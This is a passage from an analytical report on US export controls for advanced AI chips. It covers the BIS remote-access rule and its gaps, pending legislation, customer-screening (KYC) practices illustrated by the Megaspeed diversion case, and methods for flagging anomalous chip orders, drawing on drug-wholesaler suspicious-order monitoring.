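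BIS answers that the rule regulates the hardware, and describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". That is a reasonable defence for new sales, because export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with a product. It seems weaker when an operator bought its chips years ago and has now signed a contract with a new tenant, because the only "transfer" is the rental, which BIS's earlier advice had excluded.

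BIS also maintains many past deals were already illegal. The BIS (2023) rule that took effect in November 2023 required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now says this wording has always covered chips in a data centre where such a company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power. It asks companies that broke the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

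The objection has merit because BIS had told the industry for years that its rules did not cover cloud services. A company facing a penalty could argue that it had no fair notice. That argument would be less convincing from a supplier that knew in 2024 that a Malaysian data centre was being built for one Chinese tenant than from a supplier whose customer ran a general-purpose cloud.

BIS's reading has no minimum size, so it also affects current sales. A site with 500 H100s provides only 7.9 million TPP, well under the new threshold, but if one Chinese company rents the whole site, BIS would still consider the supplier to have needed a licence under the 2023 rule. Suppliers therefore have to ask what share of the data centre a tenant uses, as well as how much computing power it uses in total.

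Data centres in allied countries object to having to trace their tenants' owners and sometimes their tenants' customers, measure aggregate TPP across linked sites, and decide within weeks whether to seek a licence or drop a client. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't ban US chips from these data centres, and BIS can cite the threshold, the recommender exception and case-by-case licensing as limits on the rule's reach. BIS is accepting public comments until January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

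### What US law leaves uncovered

The new control does not cover renting computing power located in the United States. Because chips in a US data centre have not left the country, there is no export or foreign transfer to license, as National Law Review explains. A Chinese company could rent 20,000 chips in Texas without triggering the rule, although older restrictions on helping weapons or military intelligence projects would still apply to the US provider. The January 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer.

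A restricted-country company can also divide its business among unconnected providers. Ten providers could each rent it 300 B200s, for 3,000 chips in all, and each would stay below 12,000,000 TPP. Training one model across ten separate sites is difficult, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". But the providers might not know that the customer had connected them, and the rule does not require any of them to ask the others.

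For anyone worried about dangerous AI in general, the larger gap is that the rule depends on nationality. A reckless American or British developer could rent 100,000 chips without any supplier having to ask about its safety practices, while the licence requirement would apply to even a careful Chinese developer at 334 B200s. California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act do address safety, but they place their duties on developers and impose nothing comparable on the companies that sell or rent them chips.

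US export law also contains no general duty to report a suspicious order. Suppliers and data centres make several kinds of filing to BIS, and suspicion alone triggers none of them:

| Filing with BIS | Who makes it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Supplier or data centre operator | A sale to one of the five countries, or actual or presumed knowledge of use above the threshold |
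| Monthly report | Supplier | A sale to an exempt US-headquartered recipient in the five countries |
| Recommender-system report | Whoever relies on the exception | Providing computing power under the exception |
| Voluntary self-disclosure | A company that may have broken the rules | Its own possible violation; BIS encourages disclosure but doesn't require it |

A seller that still has doubts after making inquiries can apply for a licence or drop the deal. If it drops the deal, it doesn't have to tell anyone, and the buyer can try another reseller. US law is stricter in some other trades. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and drug distributors must tell the Drug Enforcement Administration about opioid orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency. The AI Diffusion Rule's advance notices would have given BIS some of the same information about chips, without requiring the seller to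 judge whether an order was suspicious.

### Bills before Congress

Congress may soon add to these duties. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act in the final annual defence bill. This was the last approval the two measures needed from congressional leaders. Neither is law yet, because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

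The Chip Security Act would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to verify whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lists periodic audits at the customer's site among the possible methods. The bill as introduced in May 2025 would also have made licensed exporters report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. If that clause is in the final text, it will create a reporting duty that the November rule lacks, though only for chips that have already been sold.

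The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions on Chinese access to US chips through overseas data centres. These provisions could strengthen the legal basis of the November rule, depending on their wording.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, the US bill that BIS had wanted, has made less progress. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law, and Eastland's report does not list it among the measures going into the defence bill. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access by foreign persons (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). In June, Representative Lawler (2026) proposed adding it to the defence bill, in a version that defines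 remote access as use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. That definition does not require the chip to be abroad, so the bill could also close the gap for data centres inside the United States.

### Duties in other countries

US rules apply to many foreign companies because they cover the chips even after export, but some governments have added other duties. Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting US-made high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, needs a permit. The ministry cited a law requiring companies to give 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that they know or reasonably suspect will be misused. Nothing in US export law comes as close to a duty to report suspicious orders. But the Malaysian requirement applies only when chips leave or pass through the country, so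 a Chinese company renting them in a Malaysian data centre would not trigger it. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could reveal chips that were imported but never used.

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation similarly requires exporters to notify the national authority if they are aware that an unlisted product is for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. The authority then decides whether to require a licence. Awareness is a higher standard than the reasonable suspicion that triggers the duty in Malaysia, and training a commercial AI model would not normally be one of these uses.

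Taiwan relies more on naming restricted buyers. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted entities. Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply strategic goods to anyone on the list. Sales teams can easily check customers against it, but a new front company will not be on it.

Singapore controls exports of strategic goods under its own law and has said it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It can still act against buyers who deceive their suppliers. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who the end users would be. Such a case depends on the supplier having asked about the end user and kept a record of the answer.

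## Checking the customer before the sale

US export rules generally let a seller take a customer's word until something looks wrong. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its standing guidance on KYC, puts no duty on exporters to verify a customer's statements unless a red flag appears or another rule requires it. For advanced AI chips, BIS asks for more. Its May 2025 guidance lists seven things a seller should do when it takes on a new customer or assesses a compute provider:

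1. Find out when the customer incorporated.
2. Trace its ownership, to see whether any party or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country.
3. Establish the end user and end use, and whether the order fits the customer's line of business.
4. Warn the customer that sending the chips to certain countries requires a licence.
5. Obtain a signed certification that names every party and the intended use, and rules out military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.
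6. Obtain a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers.
7. Find out whether the site can run 10 megawatts or more of such servers, and look harder if it can.

Skipping these steps isn't in itself illegal, but A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* warns that BIS could treat the omission as wilful avoidance of the facts, which counts as a reason to know of a violation. A careful seller will therefore treat the steps as compulsory. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* describes the approach as using the threat of enforcement to get companies to adopt stricter voluntary checks.

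Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard the check can be. According to International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*, the company split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, became an official Nvidia cloud partner the same year, and bought nearly $5 billion of Nvidia hardware over three years. US authorities are investigating whether some of that hardware went to China illegally. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says a Singaporean investigation ended without action against it.

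### Identity and ownership

The seller first asks for the company's legal name, registration number, address and website, and asks a new customer for a copy of its business licence. Because a customer could forge the licence, the seller should get the company's entry directly from the business registry. A front company seldom needs a forgery, since registering a real company is cheap, so the seller should then find out whether the company actually does business.

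Most of BIS's red flags on identity are signs that the customer's business does not exist. The customer may give only a home address for an order too large for personal use, or an address that belongs to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. It may have almost no online presence, or its English website may not match the version in another language. BIS also lists an address that is the same as, or similar to, that of a company on a US restricted list. This sign is weak in financial centres, where hundreds of unrelated companies may register at one agent's office, so the seller should ask where the staff work and send someone to check.

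A visit to Megaspeed would have raised questions. Its Singapore headquarters was nearly empty, and one of its other offices was in a shopping mall. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, relaying a New York Times investigation, also reports a derelict shop outside Kuala Lumpur. But the reporters found a data centre too. A cloud company can run a lot of hardware with few office staff, so an empty office is a reason to inquire but not enough to refuse the order.

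The seller next asks for an ownership chart from the customer up to its ultimate parent, showing the percentage held at each level and the names of directors and large shareholders. A dishonest customer can leave out a layer or put shares in the name of a nominee, who holds them for someone else. The seller can check each company on the chart against its registry filings and the parent's published accounts. Some registries don't publish shareholders, and none will show a private agreement with a nominee. The source of the money may be more informative, because a shareholder with no visible means of paying for $50 million of servers is probably acting for someone else.

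BIS also counts it as a red flag if a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a company on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US goods. The flag is stronger if the seller used to supply the listed company with the same product.

An accurate ownership chart may still leave out information a seller needs. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated from outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Znews reports that Megaspeed's predecessor, 7Road, was a Chinese gaming and cloud company with past ties to state-backed investors. A seller who asked only about current shareholders would have been reassured. Asking who had owned the business before, and how the new owners paid for it, would have given the seller something to investigate.

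### Screening against government lists

The seller then checks every name it has collected, including owners, directors and freight forwarders, against the Entity List and the other US lists of restricted parties. Screening software does this in seconds, but it can only search for the names the customer supplied.

Companies can also come under suspicion long before they are listed. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 but added the company to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. A seller who searched the list while Megaspeed was accumulating chips would not have found the company on it.

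Name searches also miss the unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies. BIS has a rule covering these, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027 as part of a trade truce with China. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that it would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together hold 50% or more, so stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies would be enough. The rule would also apply through chains of ownership. If a listed company held half of firm A, and A held half of firm B, both firms would be covered, although the listed company's indirect share of B would be only 25%. If the listed company instead held 49% of A, and no other listed party held a stake in either firm, neither would be covered automatically, even if the listed company chose A's board. A seller who checks only for 50% ownership will miss owners who have arranged their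 holdings to stay below that threshold.

The rule does not cover US companies, whoever owns them. This matters because a restricted party may be involved in selling the chips. Trade records cited by Znews indicate that most of Megaspeed's chips came from the US arm of a Chinese company that had been penalized for supplying technology to the military. Sellers therefore need to screen intermediaries as carefully as the customer.

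A seller's private list can fail too. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission. If so, the screening worked and somebody overrode it. If not, the block either missed a wholly owned subsidiary or didn't reach the other companies selling Nvidia's chips.

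### End user, end use and line of business

The main document for this step is an end-user certificate, in which the customer names who will operate the hardware and says what it will be used for. BIS suggests asking whether the customer will use the chips itself, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. A reseller should name the next buyer. A compute provider should state that it isn't giving companies from restricted countries access to train AI models. Since November 2026, the seller also has to ask for records of the provider's own customer checks.

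NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that anyone planning to divert the goods will lie on the end-user certificate. The seller can call the named end user on a phone number it found independently, and can ask a compute provider for its signed contracts with tenants. A false certificate can still serve as evidence in a fraud case like Singapore's.

The seller then compares the stated use with the customer's line of business. BIS's standard example of a mismatch is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Annual reports, registry filings and financial statements can show what a company did before it sought chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors with local expertise make this comparison, because the records can be hard to obtain in some countries and customers can falsify those they provide.

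Comparing an order with the customer's business works poorly for compute providers, because almost any number of chips fits a company that rents them out. A front company only has to describe itself as an AI cloud. Technical knowledge is harder to fake. BIS lists as red flags a customer who doesn't know how the product performs but wants it anyway, and one who declines routine installation, training or maintenance. A sales engineer can also ask questions that a real operator will be able to answer, such as how the servers will be connected, which software will schedule the work and who will repair failed machines.

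### Power, cooling and space

A customer with no place to run its servers is probably planning to send them elsewhere. BIS therefore treats it as a red flag if the installation address is unknown, if the consignee is a freight forwarder or other business with no need for so many chips, or if the data centre cannot confirm that it has the necessary power, cooling and space.

The seller can check for itself whether the customer's site could run the hardware. Ten GB200 racks need about 2.1 megawatts, including power for cooling and other site systems, and they need liquid cooling, which many older data centres lack. A site with only half a megawatt to spare could not run them, so a customer who names one has either made a mistake or given the wrong address.

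The data centre's written statement can mislead even when it is true. The site may have 5 megawatts but have promised them to other tenants, or the customer may have named the same empty hall in orders to four different sellers. The seller should ask the data centre directly for the lease and the amount of power set aside for this customer, and compare the answer with the site's grid connection agreement. BIS recommends visiting the site or using an independent certified auditor. Only checks after delivery can show whether the chips stay at the site.

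### Companies founded after October 2022

BIS asks for the date of incorporation because nobody needed a front company to buy advanced AI chips until October 2022, when BIS first restricted their export to China. A company that was founded after that and immediately ordered restricted hardware might exist only to evade the restrictions.

The AI boom began at almost the same time, which makes screening harder for sellers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and investors have since financed many new developers and compute providers. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year Megaspeed split off from its parent, so a seller looking only at incorporation dates would have put the two companies in the same category.

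Suppose 20 of 1,000 buyers are fronts, and 18 of the fronts and 40% of the 980 honest buyers are new companies. The seller would then have 410 new companies to examine, of which 18 would be fronts. Learning that a buyer is new would raise the chance that it is a front only from 2% to 4.4%, and the seller would question roughly 22 honest companies for each front. In an older industry where only 5% of honest buyers were new, learning this would raise the chance to 27%.

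An evader can also buy a dormant company founded before 2022. The founding date is still worth collecting because it is easy to check and helps the seller decide what to check next. If a new company has known founders, named investors and a signed lease, its recent founding is not a concern. If it has none of these, its recent founding adds to the doubt.

### Enhanced checks and audits

Avellar and Grunewald (September 2026) propose making customer checks more thorough and uniform. Under their enhanced KYC checks, exporters handling cases that BIS defines as high-risk would use automated platforms to search corporate filings for hidden links. The exporters would also submit a standard form confirming that they had verified the beneficial owners and resolved any red flags. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS may eventually need to accredit the platforms, because their reliability depends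 on the quality of their data.

Know-your-customer (KYC) compliance audits would check whether exporters had vetted their customers properly. An accredited auditor or platform would produce a machine-readable report on each customer that bought more than a set number of chips within 12 months. A system at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would compare the reports with licences and shipping records, flag any missing reports, and pass high-risk cases to staff.

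| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC checks | Established | Medium | Incomplete data on owners; no use after the sale |
| KYC compliance audits | Relatively established | Medium | Exporters may not report that a customer has passed the threshold |
| Comparing use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | A front company can choose a suitable line of business |

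"Medium" means a sophisticated actor could get around the method, and "low" means an adversary with moderate resources could defeat it alone. The ratings are the two researchers' judgements. Nobody has tested them, for example by sending fictitious front companies to sellers and counting how many get through. The ratings seem plausible, though the one for enhanced KYC may be too high in countries that keep shareholders secret.

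The audits could help most with a buyer who splits an order, but this depends on the threshold, which Avellar and Grunewald leave open. If ten front companies each bought 400 chips, BIS would receive no reports with a threshold of 500 chips. With a threshold of 300, it would receive ten reports that it could compare, but there would be more paperwork.

### The seller's conflict of interest

In all of these checks, a company is looking for reasons to turn down revenue. The salesperson who knows the customer best may earn a commission on the order. BIS tries to counter these incentives by warning in its guidance that a firm can be liable for what any employee knows, so keeping the compliance department uninformed is no defence.

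*Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. According to the investigation, Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding that team. In spring 2025, Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then at a Washington think tank, that they checked each customer's power supply, place of incorporation, backers and any Chinese owners. Allen says they claimed that this process made smuggling impossible. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over the smuggling to China of 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. Nvidia requires buyers of such servers to certify where and how they will use them, but an insider can tell a buyer which answers will pass.

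Sellers also try to influence how much they have to check. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), relaying reporting by Semafor, describes negotiations in January 2026 over the terms for selling H200 chips to China. Officials wanted sellers to know their cloud customers before shipping, which Nvidia's general counsel called a deal-killer. Officials also wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. A buyer of 30,000 H200s could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, so the higher threshold could have exempted some very large training projects. BIS said agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions.

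Nvidia's defenders partly blame the government. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, told the New York Times that box-checking had been enough in the industry and that regulators should say exactly what they want. He has a point, since much of the May 2025 guidance is advice. But vague rules don't explain shipments to a customer that the seller had itself decided to block.

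The conflict between screening customers and making sales is probably weaker when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell a refused customer's allocation to someone else. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that Nvidia now requires AI clouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips. A small reseller that refuses its largest order of the year, however, may not find another buyer.

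Nvidia has also changed its internal oversight. In November 2026 it set up a board committee on export compliance, which will meet at least quarterly and work with independent experts, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*. It is also hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report directly to chief executive Jensen Huang, among others, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. These changes should make it harder for a sales team to overrule a compliance officer, but they do less to constrain senior management. The New York Times reviewed an internal schedule that listed a July 2025 meeting between Huang and Megaspeed's chair, a month after the block, although it is unknown whether they met.

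### Accredited outside auditors

An outside auditor doesn't lose a commission when a sale falls through. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald presents a proposal, written with Onni Aarne, to require importers of certain goods to hire a for-profit auditor accredited by BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, and manufacturers could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor who didn't carry it out.

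One argument for outside help is that BIS can do little itself. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year across every kind of controlled product. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that auditors could monitor a million AI chips for about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the purchase price, with 6 to 14 BIS staff running the programme. That budget pays for about 840 inspections at roughly $3,000 each, a price that seems low for visits to remote sites. But even at ten times that price, inspections would cost only 0.05% of the chips' purchase price a year. The estimate covers monitoring after delivery, so investigating owners before the sale would cost extra.

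Outside auditors could also use records that a seller might overlook. Nvidia told the US government that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and found the hardware where it should be. According to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*, Bloomberg's analysis of trade records indicated that Nvidia's count had left out 50,000 chips sold through its hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected further warehouses holding the missing hardware, but wouldn't say how many chips it found. An auditor with access to customs data and the partners' sales records could have started from the full number.

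But an outside auditor can have a conflict of interest too. Under the proposal, the importer chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors known to be strict may lose business to more lenient ones. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has already hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance. The firm may do the work well, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a reviewer chosen by the company under suspicion.

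Evidence from the clothing industry suggests that an auditor's formal independence doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied a global clothing brand's inspections of its suppliers and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside ones. The result may not carry over to chips, because a clothing brand is checking the factories it buys from and wants to avoid a scandal, whereas a chip seller is checking the customers who pay it.

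Accredited auditors seem worth using for large orders from new customers in countries with a high risk of diversion, provided that BIS assigns the auditor and collects the fee. Otherwise, the buyer or seller could pick a lenient one. The seller should stay liable for ignoring what it knows, or it will treat a clean audit as permission to stop asking questions. BIS could also send a second auditor, who hasn't seen the first report, to a random sample of approved customers. Comparing the two reports would begin to show how often these checks miss something, which nobody currently knows.

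## Recognising orders of unusual size or timing

Identity checks can fail when a customer has a convincing story. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 baseboards, each able to connect up to eight H100s, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Lenovo's compliance staff heard that the chips were for an American end user, but according to The Wire China the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A seller in Lenovo's position can also check whether the order fits the supposed user, by asking whether that user has ever needed 480 such chips, has somewhere to run them and can pay for them.

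An order is anomalous if it is much larger or more frequent than the seller has reason to expect, or if it comes at an unexpected time. The seller can base these expectations on the customer's history, finances, and declared purpose and site, and on comparisons with similar customers.

### Four baselines

The customer's history is the easiest baseline to use because the seller already has the records. A company that used to buy two servers a year and now wants 60 may have won a big contract, or it may have begun buying for someone else. A first order has no history to compare it with, and the comparison won't reveal a customer that has diverted chips from the start, because the earlier diversions look like normal business.

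A seller can compare a customer's first order with what other customers of similar type, age and region buy. A chip designer or large distributor has enough customers to do this, but a small reseller may have only a handful. The comparison also works better for university departments, which tend to buy similar amounts, than for AI clouds, where one may buy 50 chips and another 100,000. This gives a front company a further reason to pose as a cloud.

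The declared purpose implies a rough number of chips. A hospital group that wants to adapt an existing model to its own records might need a few dozen for some weeks, and would struggle to explain an order for a thousand. The site's power and cooling limit the number further. Avellar and Grunewald also count a configuration that doesn't suit the declared location as a red flag. An example would be liquid-cooled racks for a hall that has only air cooling.

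For the financial baseline, the seller compares the order's price with the customer's revenue, capital and borrowing. Many honest AI companies spend far more than they earn, so the money they have raised is a better guide than their revenue.

Some diverted orders would look normal against all four. In November 2026 the server builder Gigabyte traced a GB300 rack found in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had shipped the 72-chip rack as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had the export permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations. One rack is a normal size for a trial. The only oddity in the reported order history is that later deliveries were smaller, whereas a satisfied customer would normally buy more after a sample.

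Orders on the Chinese black market can be small. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a vendor who told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A smuggler could supply that trade without placing an order that stood out.

### BIS's red flags on quantity and history

Three of the red flags in BIS's May 2025 guidance concern the amount a customer buys:

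- The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The customer received some before then, but its purchases have risen significantly since.
- The consignee, meaning the party that is to receive the goods, is in a business that doesn't normally need many such chips, such as a freight forwarder, a mail centre or a retailer outside electronics.

Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that BIS designed the comparison with pre-2022 purchases specifically for AI chips, while exporters already knew many of the other red flags from earlier guidance on Russia and Iran.

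The two flags on purchase history together cover almost every customer, because a buyer either started after October 2022 or has very likely bought more since. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. A customer that kept its share of the market would therefore have been buying about 37 times as much at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2022. BIS doesn't define a "significant increase". The most useful reading is probably an increase well beyond the market's, since a seller that investigated every increase would be investigating nearly all its customers.

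The consignee flag is much more selective, because few freight forwarders have any use for AI servers. Applying it still takes some judgement, since BIS's examples include financial institutions, and a large bank may well run its own AI hardware.

### How drug wholesalers look for suspicious orders

For about half a century, a federal regulation has required US drug wholesalers to design and operate a system for identifying suspicious orders of controlled drugs, and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large or small, unusually frequent or infrequent, or substantially different from a normal pattern. According to Analysis Group's *Making the Right Call*, DEA has provided little guidance beyond that wording, so wholesalers had to work out for themselves what "unusual" meant.

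A court case shows how one of them did it. Masters Pharmaceutical, which sold drugs in bulk to pharmacies, paid $500,000 in 2009 to settle DEA charges that it had failed to report suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. It also agreed to build a monitoring system. Judge Pillard (2017), in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, describes how it worked. For each drug, a computer program looked up the customer's highest monthly total in the previous six calendar months and treated it as the customer's limit. The program held the customer's latest order in any of three cases:

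- The customer's total for a 30-day period exceeded the limit.
- The customer had placed more orders in 30 days than in any of the six months.
- The timing of the order didn't fit the customer's usual pattern.

Staff then had to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and verify it independently. They also had to get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month, which showed how much of its business was in controlled drugs. If the order still looked suspicious, Masters was supposed to report it and refuse to ship it.

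The program did hold orders, but staff often deleted them, or reduced them until they no longer triggered a hold and then shipped them. Staff also accepted explanations without checking them. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone, a powerful opioid, because it served two small nursing homes, and Masters has no record of asking for the homes' names. Employees repeatedly noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but reported nothing to DEA.

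DEA revoked Masters' registration, and in 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the decision. An administrative judge had earlier sided largely with Masters, reasoning that a wholesaler had to report an order only if it found that diversion was likely. The appeals court accepted DEA's much lower standard. Under that standard, an order of unusual size, pattern or frequency is suspicious from the start, and the wholesaler must report it unless an investigation dispels the suspicion. A wholesaler can report the order and decline to ship it without investigating, but before shipping it must verify the customer's explanation, document it and resolve every red flag.

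The court also agreed that size, pattern and frequency are only examples of what can make an order suspicious. DEA had pointed to a pharmacy whose customers paid cash for 85% of their controlled-drug prescriptions, and to others where controlled drugs made up 60% or more of sales. Another pharmacy paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, which suggested it was making its money elsewhere. A chip seller could look for the same sign in a cloud company whose rental prices would never cover the cost of its servers.

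None of this stopped the opioid epidemic, and annual US deaths from prescription painkillers more than quadrupled between 1999 and 2017. Such a system can fail because a supplier doesn't act on its own alarms, as happened at Masters. It can also fail because, when limits are based on a customer's own history, a pharmacy that has always sold to the black market looks normal.

The government also failed to combine the reports, which were meant to show DEA what sellers saw at every stage of the supply chain. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* found that DEA didn't capture enough data to detect opioid diversion promptly, and that one of its main databases for spotting trends had multiple deficiencies. Hull (2018), in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, adds that even after the Masters ruling, the industry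 still complained that DEA had not clarified its reporting rules.

Chip sellers could cheaply avoid Masters' worst mistakes by logging every hold and every later change to the order, and by allowing only someone outside the sales team to release a held order. The government's role is harder to copy because US law doesn't require chip sellers to report suspicious orders.

### Adapting the tests to AI chips

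A chip seller should first add up the TPP that each ownership group has bought over the past 12 months. A rolling period is better than a calendar year because a buyer could split a large order between December and January to keep each year's total low.

Sellers should group customers by owner, because one owner can buy through many companies. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese firms had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips through subsidiaries abroad. Since front companies hide their owners, sellers should also group customers that share a director, a delivery site or a bank account.

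A group total includes only the orders in the seller's records, so it won't reveal a buyer who splits an order among ten resellers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, proposed adding an AI chip notification requirement to US export regulations, which could give BIS some of the missing data.

#### Scoring how unusual an order is

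Measuring how far an order exceeds the average for similar customers works badly for chips because a few customers place enormous orders. Suppose the largest orders from nine similar customers were 64, 96, 128, 192, 256, 320, 512, 768 and 4,096 chips (invented figures). A common rule flags anything more than two standard deviations above the average, which here means about 3,300 chips. Without the largest customer, the limit would be about 770, so one buyer has made it more than four times as high for everyone else.

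A robust score is one that a few extreme values can't distort much. It uses the median, the middle value when the orders are in sequence, which here is 256. The seller then measures how far each customer's order is from the median and takes the middle one of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). The score is:

**score = (order − median) ÷ (1.48 × MAD)**

The 1.48 makes the score comparable with a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. Doublings are the best unit of distance for orders, so that going from 100 chips to 200 counts the same as from 1,000 to 2,000. The MAD of the nine orders is then one doubling, and a score of 2 corresponds to about 2,000 chips. Leaving out the largest customer lowers that figure only to about 1,730.

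The seller still has to choose the cut-off. A low one produces more false alarms, and a high one lets more diversions through.

#### Allowing for growth

Masters' six-month limit would be almost useless for AI chips. A customer whose purchases grew smoothly at the market rate of 2.5-fold a year would buy about 8% more each month. Each month would therefore set a new six-month high, and the program would hold an order.

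A seller can correct for this by dividing the customer's growth by the market's. If the customer bought 100 chips last year and 250 of the same model this year, it has only kept pace with the market. The seller needs to update the market rate regularly, since a rate estimated in 2023 would have been more than twice the current one.

Even after this correction, growth is a poor signal by itself, because the most important honest buyers grow faster than the market. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. Forecasts for 2026 imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have roughly four times as much computing power as a year earlier. Smaller companies grow in jumps, because a new data centre needs all its chips at about the same time. A patient smuggler, however, could increase its orders 2.5-fold a year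 and never exceed the adjusted limit.

#### Orders before a deadline

Buyers hurry when they expect a rule to tighten. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* relays a report that Chinese companies spent $16 billion on Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2025, probably because they expected the AI Diffusion Rule to cut off supplies in May. Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong in the whole previous fiscal year was $17.11 billion. Buying before a deadline is sensible and normally legal.

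Some suspect trade also takes place shortly before export controls tighten. The Tom's Hardware article *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a Hong Kong company that traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls in April.

To tell the two apart, a seller can compare a customer with others facing the same deadline. If most of them double their orders and one orders 20 times its usual amount, that customer's order needs an explanation. The seller can also ask whether the customer will be ready to install the chips when they arrive. A buyer who pays extra for fast delivery but won't have a data centre for a year may want the chips for another purpose. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, buyers who want chips without location checks will have a reason to order before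 the requirement takes effect.

#### Orders just under a threshold

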